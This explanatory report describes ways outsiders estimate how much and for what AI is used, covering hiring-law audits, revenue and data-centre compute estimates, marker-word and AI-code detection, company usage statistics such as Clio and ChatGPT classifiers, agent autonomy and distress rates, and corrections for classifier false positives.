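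A state audit in December 2025 found that the city knew little more. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt point out in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these companies came from the researchers' lists of employers that had published audits. The review therefore did not cover employers that had published none.

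The department said it saw no evidence of widespread violations. However, it relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations fully and one in part, but declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them.

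By November 2026 the department had a new commissioner and a larger budget, and was stepping up enforcement on automated decisions, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). The commissioner can also issue subpoenas, which could force employers that have published nothing to disclose what software they use. Lawmakers could make a missing disclosure more informative by requiring employers to publish a short statement whenever they decide that a tool isn't covered. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, has a similar rule. Developers have to register any system whose purpose is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, even if they decide that the system isn't high-risk.

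## Estimating how much AI is used from revenue, hardware, text and code

A register can show that an organisation has an AI system, but it rarely shows how much anyone uses it. This matters because the harm from failures grows with use. If a developer halves the rate at which its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice while use of the chatbot triples, the total amount of dangerous advice rises by half. Outsiders also need to divide failures by use to calculate a failure rate, so if they overestimate use threefold, the system will look three times safer than it is.

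AI companies publish some statistics, mostly about what people use AI for. Outsiders can also estimate the amount of use from customers' spending, the hardware that runs the models, and the traces AI leaves in text and code.

### Revenue divided by price

Developers usually charge businesses by the token, which suggests a simple estimate:

tokens sold = revenue / average price per token

A company that has $10 billion in annual revenue and charges an average of $2 per million tokens sells 5 × 10^15 tokens a year, or about 14 trillion a day. Outsiders can see list prices but seldom know what large customers pay after discounts. If they divide revenue by the lowest price anyone pays, they get an upper limit on paid use.

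Subscriptions make it harder to estimate use from revenue. Someone who pays $20 a month and never opens the product adds to revenue but not to use, while a heavy user may get far more tokens than $20 would buy at list prices. Free use brings in little or no revenue, so total use can be well above any upper bound on paid use.

Even the revenue figure can be wrong by a lot. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $70 billion. In October, Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026) put it at nearly $50 billion and cited a source who said the gap came mainly from an attempt to make the number comparable with Anthropic's. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) describes how the two companies count sales through partners differently. If a customer pays $100 for Claude through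 a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the provider's cut as an expense. For some partner sales, OpenAI records only the part it keeps.

Other accounts explain the $70 billion figure differently. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that a source told CNBC the number was $68 billion and counted gross revenue from partnerships with companies such as Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports instead that investors applied 70% growth to an earlier estimate of $40 billion, which also gives $68 billion.

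The full amount that customers pay is the better figure for estimating use, because they get tokens for the whole $100. So the higher number may be more useful, if it did come from counting partner sales in full. Using it instead of the lower one raises the estimate of use by 40%. The choice matters much less for Anthropic. Reuters calculated that Anthropic pays partners about 16% of what it earns through them, and that those sales made up half of its revenue last year. Switching to OpenAI's method would therefore cut Anthropic's reported revenue by about 8%, in the middle of the 6–10% range that a source gave Axios.

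"Annualised" revenue is often one month's revenue multiplied by 12. OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion in September works out to about $4.2 billion a month. It had earned $6.7 billion in the entire second quarter, so using the $50 billion figure to estimate the past year's use would give a number that is far too high.

Prices also change quickly. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI cut the price of its Terra model by 80% in the summer of 2026, which means the same revenue now represents five times as many tokens. Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* cites an index in which prices for leading American models fell by almost a quarter in the weeks after mid-July. If a company's prices fell that much while its revenue grew by 20%, it would have sold about 60% more tokens. Over longer periods, Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a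 fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level, so a price from a year ago may be badly out of date.

### From satellite images to chips

A company can't serve more tokens than its chips can process, so computing capacity also limits total use, including free use. Epoch AI estimates capacity both from chip sales and from the data centers that house the chips.

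The sales estimates rely on financial reports and analysts' figures. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the January 2026 estimate of the world's total was more than 15 million H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the peak speed of an Nvidia H100, about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second in 8-bit format. This unit is used instead of a count of chips because newer chips are faster. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips designed by Google, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that their combined computing speed doubled.

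To find data centres, researchers search news reports, company announcements and building permits, then look for the sites in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units are the most informative, because almost all the electricity that chips consume turns into heat. Researchers identify the type of unit, count the fans and calculate

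IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead

where IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment can draw, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. The number of chips is then

chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other computing equipment)

Epoch AI often assumes that a building's IT power is 1.74 times the power its chips draw. A building with 100 megawatts of IT power and chips that draw 1,000 watts each would therefore hold about 57,000 chips. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch AI infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

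Permits can confirm estimates made from satellite images. Images of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers with two large fans each, from which Epoch AI used its model to calculate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The flow of cooling water given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Permits for diesel generators also help because companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site, although this is becoming less common at the largest sites.

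In less direct comparisons, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of the reference values. The researchers had adjusted the model to fit some of those values, so it may do worse on new sites. Epoch AI estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much bigger errors. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the model can't assess them. The calculations are public, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the methodology doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work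 harder to repeat.

The database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%, so adding up its entries would give far less than the true total. Outsiders also often don't know which company uses a data centre, because AI developers rent much of their capacity under secret agreements.

A developer's spending can help estimate how much its AI is used. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At an assumed $2 an hour per H100 equivalent, that would pay for about 2.3 million H100 equivalents running all quarter. This total includes whatever Anthropic used to train models and run experiments.

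### From chips to tokens

At about two operations per active parameter for each token, a group of chips can process

tokens per day = operations per second × utilisation × 86,400 / (2 × active parameters)

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day and utilisation is the average over the whole day, including any hours when the chips sit idle.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the whole site has 199,000 H100 equivalents, or about 3.9 × 10^20 operations per second. If Google used all of them to serve a model with 100 billion active parameters at 10% utilisation, the site could process about 17 trillion tokens a day. Google hasn't disclosed the parameter count or the utilisation, so the table shows how the result changes with other plausible values.

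| Active parameters | 5% utilisation | 10% utilisation | 30% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 billion | 17 trillion | 34 trillion | 102 trillion |
| 100 billion | 8.5 trillion | 17 trillion | 51 trillion |
| 400 billion | 2.1 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 13 trillion |

The highest figure is 48 times the lowest, even though the chips are the same in every case. An error of 1.4 times in the site's power is small by comparison. Learning more about the model and how efficiently it runs would therefore improve the estimate more than sharper satellite images would.

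Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, which makes their utilisation hard to guess. Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index accounts for this waiting time. By that measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while 8-bit computing speed grew by a factor of 2.6. Using the formula with the same utilisation in both years would underestimate the later capacity by more than 40%.

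Capacity also gives only an upper limit on use. Under the table's middle assumptions, 15 million H100 equivalents could process about 1,300 trillion tokens a day. That is more than 150,000 tokens for every person on Earth, roughly the length of a long novel. Actual use is probably much lower, partly because developers need many of the chips for training and experiments.

Outsiders can compare the hardware estimate with the revenue estimate. The company that sold 14 trillion tokens a day would need about 160,000 H100 equivalents under the same assumptions. If it seems to have only 20,000, the assumed price, model size or utilisation must be wrong, or it has chips that outsiders haven't found.

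Neither method shows how many tasks the tokens represent. Seventeen trillion tokens could be 8.5 billion short chats of 2,000 tokens or 17 million agent tasks of a million tokens each. Estimating how often a system fails per task requires knowing which figure is closer to the actual number.

### Marker words in published text

Some words became much more common in research papers after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of papers containing "delve" rose from 0.056% in 2022 to 0.793% in 2024, according to figures cited in *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025). Researchers can use such words to estimate how many authors in a large collection of papers used AI, though one "delve" doesn't prove that a particular author did.

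The mixture method treats the collection as a blend of human and AI-assisted documents. If s is the share that is AI-assisted, then

observed frequency = (1 − s) × human frequency + s × AI frequency

and therefore

s = (observed frequency − human frequency) / (AI frequency − human frequency)

Suppose a marker word appears in 1% of human documents, 5% of AI-assisted documents and 2% of the documents observed. The AI-assisted share is then (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. If AI-assisted documents actually contain the word only 3% of the time, the share is 50%. If human authors have picked up the word and now use it in 1.5% of documents, the share is about 14%. Studies use many words at once to reduce the error from any one of them, but their estimates can still be wrong if human or AI writing habits have changed in general.

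*Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 1,121,912 papers from January 2020 to September 2024. The method requires samples of AI text to measure the AI frequencies. If researchers gave a model only the title of a paper, it would invent results and write unrealistic prose. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a way to avoid this, in which a model reduces a human paragraph to an outline and then writes a new paragraph from the outline.

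For September 2024, the method estimated an AI share of 23% in computer science abstracts on arXiv, where researchers post papers before formal publication, and 9% in the abstracts of Nature's journals. Its error was below 3.5% in earlier tests, according to *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026), which uses a version of the method that estimates the share of AI-generated sentences within a paper. Those tests don't measure how well the method works on text from newer models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) applied word frequencies from computer science abstracts written before November 2023 to both papers and peer reviews, but newer models may use different words more often, and reviews are a different kind of text from abstracts.

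The choice of AI samples can greatly change the estimate. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) notes that two mixture studies of largely the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 reached estimates of 35% and 18% because they used different models and prompts.

Holzwarth and her colleagues therefore didn't use AI samples. Instead, they put 100% into the formula, the highest possible rate at which a word can appear in AI-assisted documents, which gives the smallest possible share. For example, "these" appeared in 50% of biomedical abstracts in December 2025, compared with the 33% expected from the 2018 to 2022 trend. If human writing continued to follow that trend, at least (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%, of the abstracts were AI-assisted.

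One word gives a weak lower bound because many AI-assisted abstracts won't contain it. The researchers got closer to the true share by counting documents with at least one word from a large set, since nearly every AI-assisted document will contain one of them. They applied this to 1,194,287 biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025 and got these estimates for December 2025:

| Part of the paper | Whole part | Random passage of up to 255 words |
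|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 68% | 67% |
| Methods | 54% | 32% |
| Discussion | 78% | 68% |
| Full paper | 89% | 40% |

The 89% is the share of papers that showed any sign of AI help, not the share of text that AI wrote. The help may have been only polishing the English. Estimates for all of 2025 ranged from 28% for papers from the UK to 85% for papers from South Korea, which fits the idea that many authors use AI to write in a foreign language.

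In a simulation with 100,000 documents a year, the estimate was always within two percentage points of the true share. But the simulated human authors never changed their habits, so the simulation didn't test the method's main weakness. Real authors may copy AI's style or deliberately avoid it, and the researchers don't know which effect is stronger. With the word set used to compare countries, 83% of papers contained a marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, which gives a share of about 71% if human writing stayed the same. If the figure for human-written papers had risen to 88%, the share would be 58%. A small rise changes the estimate this much because few human-written papers lacked the words in 2022.

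Surveys offer some support for the high estimates. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, more than 70% of respondents said they used AI to help with writing, close to the 77% that Holzwarth and colleagues estimated for full papers over that year. But the survey covered a wider range of fields, so the match may be partly coincidence.

### AI-written code

Researchers can study code in a similar way, because AI tends to write it in a recognisable style. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on human-written Python functions (short, self-contained blocks of code) and AI versions of the same functions. To make the AI versions, one model described each human-written function in English and another wrote new code from the description. Given one human and one AI function, the classifier rated the AI function as more likely to be AI-written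 96.4% of the time.

One study of code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, estimated that AI wrote 30.1% of Python functions by American contributors in December 2024. The figure was 24.3% for Germany and 11.7% for China, where many programmers use a different site. The American estimate was close to what Microsoft and Google had said about their own code. The companies' figures are only a partial check on the estimate, since they cover private code and may define AI-written code differently. The estimate is also two years old, and coding agents have become far more capable since.

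More recent studies look for labels that agents leave behind, such as a configuration file or a line naming the agent as co-author. *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) found such traces in 72% of 12,794 projects started after August 2025, compared with 26% of older ones. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gave an earlier estimate of 15–19% for GitHub projects in October 2025. Many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and their makers are probably keener on agents than most programmers. But 27% of the new projects whose files pointed to an agent had no code changes attributable to one, so some use probably left no visible trace.

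The share of projects with a trace of AI is a poor measure of how much of the work AI does. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched more than 180 million code repositories and counted commits, which are saved changes to a project. Excluding routine bots, AI-labelled commits made up 1.6% of all commits in December 2025 and 6.7% in March 2026 in projects that had at least one.

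The detection method also determines which agents seem popular. The table compares the researchers' count of commits up to late 2025 with another team's count of pull requests (proposals to add code to a project) up to July 2025.

| Agent | Pull requests | Commits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |

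Codex often works through pull requests, and merging these can erase the agent's name from the commit record. Claude Code usually commits directly. Counting only commits or only pull requests would therefore miss one of the two most active agents almost completely. Even for Claude Code's commits, searching for its official account found only 3.3% of those found by a wider search.

Khosravani and Mockus describe their total as a lower bound, because many AI-assisted commits have no label. But the total also includes some commits counted by mistake. When they checked samples by hand, their search for labels in commit messages was right 75% of the time in the 2025 data and 90.5% in the 2026 data. The samples covered several agents, so these percentages can't be used to correct the count for any one agent.

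Labels also change as products change. Claude's configuration files were absent from the data for December 2024 but appeared in 21,078 projects by April 2026. An incomplete search for the coding agent Replit found four commits in the 2025 data, and the corrected search found 312,705. Without the hand checks, readers might have concluded that almost nobody used Replit.

### What authors acknowledge

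Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints on arXiv acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April. In 6% of the August preprints, authors credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research.

These percentages depend on candour as well as use:

share acknowledging AI = share using AI × share of users who acknowledge it

If 60% of mathematicians used AI throughout, the rise in acknowledgments from 4% to 25% would mean that the share of users who acknowledged it grew from about 7% to 42%. If that share instead stayed the same, use must have grown about sixfold. Both probably rose, but we can't tell by how much from the acknowledgments alone.

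Earlier evidence suggests that many authors don't disclose their use of AI. Stanford HAI, a research institute, reported a mixture estimate of about 6.3% AI text in mathematics papers in early 2024, already more than the 4% of preprints that acknowledged AI two years later. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) describes a study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which only 76 disclosed the use of AI writing tools. Among the papers suspected of using such tools, about one in 40 disclosed it. Journals' AI policies don't seem to help much. According to The Scientist, researchers who examined over a million papers found that the proportion with suspected AI text was similar in journals with and without such policies.

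However, acknowledgments can reveal uses of AI that word counts miss. The mixture method would detect AI use by a mathematician who did all the mathematics alone and asked AI to tidy the introduction, but not by one who got the central idea of a proof from AI and wrote every sentence by hand. An error by the AI would probably do more damage in the second case.

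## Learning from usage statistics that AI companies release

Marker words and commit labels show that people used AI, but not what they asked for or how the exchange went. The companies that run chatbots have records of these conversations but can't publish them because they are private, so some companies release statistics instead. Outsiders can't recompute these figures, so it helps to know how the companies produce them.

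### How a conversation becomes a statistic

Anthropic uses a tool called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in *Clio* (2024). A Claude model summarizes each conversation in a sample, leaving out private details, and software groups summaries with similar meanings. Claude then gives each group a title, such as "Roleplay as Dungeon Master for tabletop RPG adventures". Clio discards groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, and a model removes any group whose description still contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

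In a trial on 5,000 conversations, about 10% contained private information, compared with 1.5% of their summaries and none of the final group descriptions. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper by outside researchers, examines how private information might still leak from such output.

The minimum group size protects privacy but hides rare behaviour. If the minimum is 50 conversations in a sample of one million, a behaviour must occur in at least one conversation in 20,000 to form its own group. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, something that happens 4,000 times a day would usually stay hidden. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio isn't useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove a behaviour is absent. Anthropic drops the minimum when its safety staff use Clio to look for abuse, so the company can see rare cases that its public figures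 leave out. In one such search, staff found and banned a network of automated accounts that were generating spam for search engines.

OpenAI sorts messages into a fixed list of categories. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. Software removed personal details, and a small model, GPT-5-mini, assigned each message to one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read the messages. A fixed list makes it easy to track a category from month to month, but it can't reveal a use that nobody thought to include.

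OpenAI and Anthropic now publish usage statistics regularly. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, covers messages up to September 2026. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) offer the aggregated figures for download in *OpenAI Signals v3.0*. Anthropic's Economic Index uses Claude conversations to study how AI is changing work.

### How accurate are the labels?

To test Clio, Anthropic had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio sorted them into 20 broad topics, 94% of them correctly. For a similar number of conversations about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it sorted 84% correctly. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the difference to overlapping categories and to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects. Since Claude both wrote and sorted the conversations, real ones may be harder to classify.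 Staff also read 200 real conversations, half of them flagged as potentially harmful, and judged 96% of Clio's summaries accurate.

OpenAI compared its model's labels with those of human raters on up to 149 public messages. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| What the label describes | Model and majority of raters | Average between two raters |
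|---|---|---|
| Whether the message is for work | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Topic | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Whether the user seems satisfied | 0.14 | 0.20 |

The work label is fairly reliable, but the satisfaction label is hardly better than chance. OpenAI also compared the satisfaction label with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that some users give. When users gave a thumbs-down, the model labelled the interaction good about as often as bad. The satisfaction label is therefore poor evidence of how often ChatGPT fails its users.

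A test on 149 messages also shows little about rare topics. Chatterji and colleagues report that 1.9% of ChatGPT messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and at that rate the test would have included about three of them. The model applied the broader label "self-expression", which includes this topic, less often than the human raters did, so the true share may be higher.

### How much freedom people give agents

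An agent's mistake can do more damage if nobody is watching. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses millions of interactions with Claude Code and Anthropic's API. In Claude Code, Claude worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it stopped or the user stepped in. One in a thousand of these stretches of work lasted more than about 42 minutes, and the length of these extreme stretches had nearly doubled in three months.

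Anthropic compares the 42 minutes that Claude spent running with METR's time horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly five hours, and concludes that people give agents less autonomy than the models can handle. But METR's figure is how long the task would take a person, and Claude may finish five hours of human work in much less than 42 minutes. Claude is also expected to fail half the time on tasks of that length, which few users would accept in work they didn't plan to check.

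Data from Anthropic's staff provide somewhat better support, although people who work at an AI company aren't typical users. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

Users can let Claude Code act without approving each step. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users do this in about 20% of sessions, and Anthropic found that the share exceeds 40% among users with at least 750 sessions. People may come to trust the agent as they use it, but the share could also be higher because people who approve everything automatically are more likely to keep using the agent. For example, if 20% of newcomers always approve everything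 automatically and are three times as likely as the others to reach 750 sessions, they will make up about 43% of the experienced users, even if nobody changes their habits. To separate the two explanations, Anthropic would have to publish figures for the same people over time.

The product also affects how much people delegate. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) used a model to rate Claude's autonomy from 1 to 5. The average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in the company's chat product and Cowork, its agent for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when doing the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, the median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt. Among sessions that used Anthropic's Sonnet models, the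 autonomy gap was 0.26 points. Figures from the chat product alone would therefore make people look more closely involved than they are across all of Anthropic's products.

Some outsiders collect their own data on agents. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* combines Claude Code usage records with GitHub activity, so it depends less on Anthropic's choices about what to publish, although its dataset is also private.

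### Signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious mental health problems or unhealthy attachment. The table gives OpenAI's rates and the numbers of people that Platformer calculated from ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of users in a week | People implied | Share of messages |
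|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some users show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them more than once. The definitions also vary within a row. For suicide, 0.15% is the share of users whose conversations include explicit signs of planning or intent, while 0.05% is the share of messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so dividing one by the other wouldn't show how many such messages each person sends.

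A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 1.2 million people show signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly total is 1.2 million. If they are different people each week, it is about 62 million. The actual total must be somewhere in between, but OpenAI's figures don't show where.

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the old rates, that would mean about 630,000 people with possible psychosis or mania and 1.35 million in each of the other groups. The update gave no new rates, so this calculation assumes that the users and their behaviour had not changed.

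Readers also can't tell from the rates whether ChatGPT caused, worsened or relieved anyone's distress. For that, they would at least need to know how it responded. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of unsatisfactory responses by 65% both in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems and in those about suicide and self-harm, but it gave only the relative change. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%, which would leave very different numbers of people with bad answers.

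OpenAI published absolute scores for a set of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, in which the new model behaved as intended 91% of the time. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, so multiplying the remaining 9% by 1.2 million people would not show how many received a bad response. Experts also disagree about what counts as a good response. The clinicians who rated responses for OpenAI agreed with one another 71–77% of the time.

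### Conversations that may weaken judgement

A chatbot can also do harm by encouraging false beliefs or making important decisions for people. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. About one in 1,300 had severe "reality distortion potential", meaning that the exchange could badly distort the user's view of the world. Fewer conversations showed signs that the kinds of harm studied had actually occurred.

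For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, the paper estimates about 300,000 conversations a day with severely vulnerable users and 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential. These estimates assume that the chatbot's users resemble Claude's. Around 40% of the Claude conversations were about software development, where the risk was minimal. If nearly all cases of reality distortion potential came from the other 60%, the rate there was about 0.13%. On a chatbot where only 4% of conversations were about software development, the overall rate would be about 0.12%, or 120,000 cases a day.

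These rates also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. One in 300, or about 0.33%, is a share of conversations, and vulnerability is a much broader category than suicidal intent. OpenAI's 0.15% is the share of ChatGPT users who showed signs of suicidal intent over a week.

### When most flags are false

All these rates come from classifiers, and even a very accurate classifier can be badly wrong about something rare. Two numbers describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of other conversations that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged rate is then

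flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the real cases that the classifier catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists use for medical tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.7% flags 0.5% of conversations. The true rate is (0.005 + 0.997 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.997 − 1), or about 0.22%. The classifier flags 5,000 out of a million conversations. About 2,230 of the million are real cases, and the classifier catches roughly 2,010 of them. The other 2,990 flags, about 60% of the total, are false.

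With the same flagged rate and sensitivity, small changes in specificity make a big difference:

| Specificity | True rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.44% | 20% |
| 99.7% | 0.22% | 60% |
| 99.6% | 0.11% | 80% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 100% |

At a specificity below 99.5%, the formula gives a negative rate, so at least one of the inputs must be wrong. Sensitivity matters much less here. With a specificity of 99.7% and a sensitivity of 70% instead of 90%, the true rate would be 0.29%.

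OpenAI acknowledges this problem, noting that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it hasn't published the sensitivity or specificity of its classifiers, so outsiders can't correct its figures. They can only calculate how much the figures would change under assumed error rates. If the 0.07% for psychosis and mania is an uncorrected flagged rate, a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.95% would reduce it to about 0.02%, or 180,000 people instead of 560,000. If the classifier instead had no false positives but missed half of the real cases, the true number would be 1.1 million.

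False alarms can also add up when a company counts users instead of messages. In July 2025, ChatGPT users sent an average of about 26 messages a week. If one flagged message were enough to count a user, a classifier that wrongly flagged 0.003% of messages would wrongly count about 0.08% of users, which is more than OpenAI's estimate for psychosis and mania. Heavy users would be the most likely to be wrongly counted. A company can avoid many of these errors by requiring several signs before it counts someone, but it may then miss people who mention a crisis only once.

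Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. To show with 95% confidence that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one ordinary conversation in 2,000, testers would need to run it on about 6,000 ordinary conversations without a false flag. The conversations should also resemble those the product receives. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged harmless discussions of combat in Dungeons & Dragons, a problem that a test set without fantasy games would have missed.

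A large sample doesn't fix classifier error. The rate of severe reality distortion potential corresponds to about 1,140 of the 1.5 million conversations, so sampling error is only about 6% either way. But if the classifier wrongly flagged one in 2,000 ordinary conversations, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false positives.

Classifier error is less of a problem for studying trends. If sensitivity and specificity stay constant, a rise in the flagged rate reflects a rise in the true rate, though the two won't grow by the same percentage. In the earlier example, if the flagged rate rose from 0.5% to 0.7%, the true rate would have doubled. However, OpenAI warns that its definitions and methods are still changing, so later figures may not be comparable with the first ones.

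### What the companies leave out

Usage statistics cover only the conversations that a company analyzes, however accurately it classifies them. Chatterji and colleagues left out users who had said they were under 18, users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, logged-out users, banned accounts and deleted conversations. Privacy was a good reason for some of these exclusions, but they probably make ChatGPT's use look safer than it is. Banned accounts are likely to include some of the worst misuse, and people may be especially likely to delete conversations about sensitive problems.

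These statistics often leave out business use too. Tamkin and colleagues' public results exclude Anthropic's business and API customers. The figures in OpenAI's *Signals individual data* exclude business accounts and Codex, and the company says they therefore likely underrepresent "business and technical use cases". If a hospital connected the model behind ChatGPT to its patient records through the API, none of these statistics would include that use.

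These gaps can create misleading trends. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages in July 2024 to about 5% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues suggest that programmers may have moved to the API and to coding agents, which their data don't cover. Someone who looked only at the chat figures might conclude that people were losing interest in AI for programming, when they were using it more.

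The period sampled also matters. Earlier editions of the Economic Index each used about a week of data; the March 2026 edition (Anthropic, 2026), for example, covered 5 to 12 February. The June edition samples conversations continuously and shows that usage varies enough for a single week to mislead. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, conversations about taxes were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from around 35% of chat and Cowork conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends. The study of reality distortion covered a week shortly before Christmas, when people may talk to chatbots about different things than in March.

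Usage of two companies' products can look more different than it is when their statistics count different sets of conversations. Programming accounts for 4.2% of all ChatGPT messages, while an earlier Anthropic study put it at 33% of work-related Claude conversations. Claude does attract more programmers, but part of the gap arises because the Anthropic figure leaves out conversations unrelated to work.

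### Comparisons with outside data

Outsiders can read some real conversations in public collections. WildChat offered free access to a chatbot that used OpenAI's models, and users agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M, released by the team behind Chatbot Arena, contains a million conversations. Unlike transcripts that people post to complain about a chatbot, these collections include many uneventful exchanges.

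The users in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M still differ from those of commercial products. Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both collections and found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney, while many LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations tested the models' limits, including a large group of requests for extreme sexual, hateful and abusive content. Coding made up 15–25% of conversations in the two collections, several times the share that OpenAI later reported for ChatGPT. The periods and categories differ, so some of that gap may be due to measurement. But an estimate from LMSYS-Chat-1M of how often ordinary people ask for abusive content would probably be far too high.

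Combining the two kinds of data can reduce this bias. Suppose that 10% of the conversations in a public collection are attempts to provoke the model, and that the model fails in 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 2.45%. If a company reports that only 1% of its conversations are such attempts, the estimate for its product falls to about 0.7%. This works only if the model and its safeguards are the same in both places and the people who try to provoke it are equally skilled.

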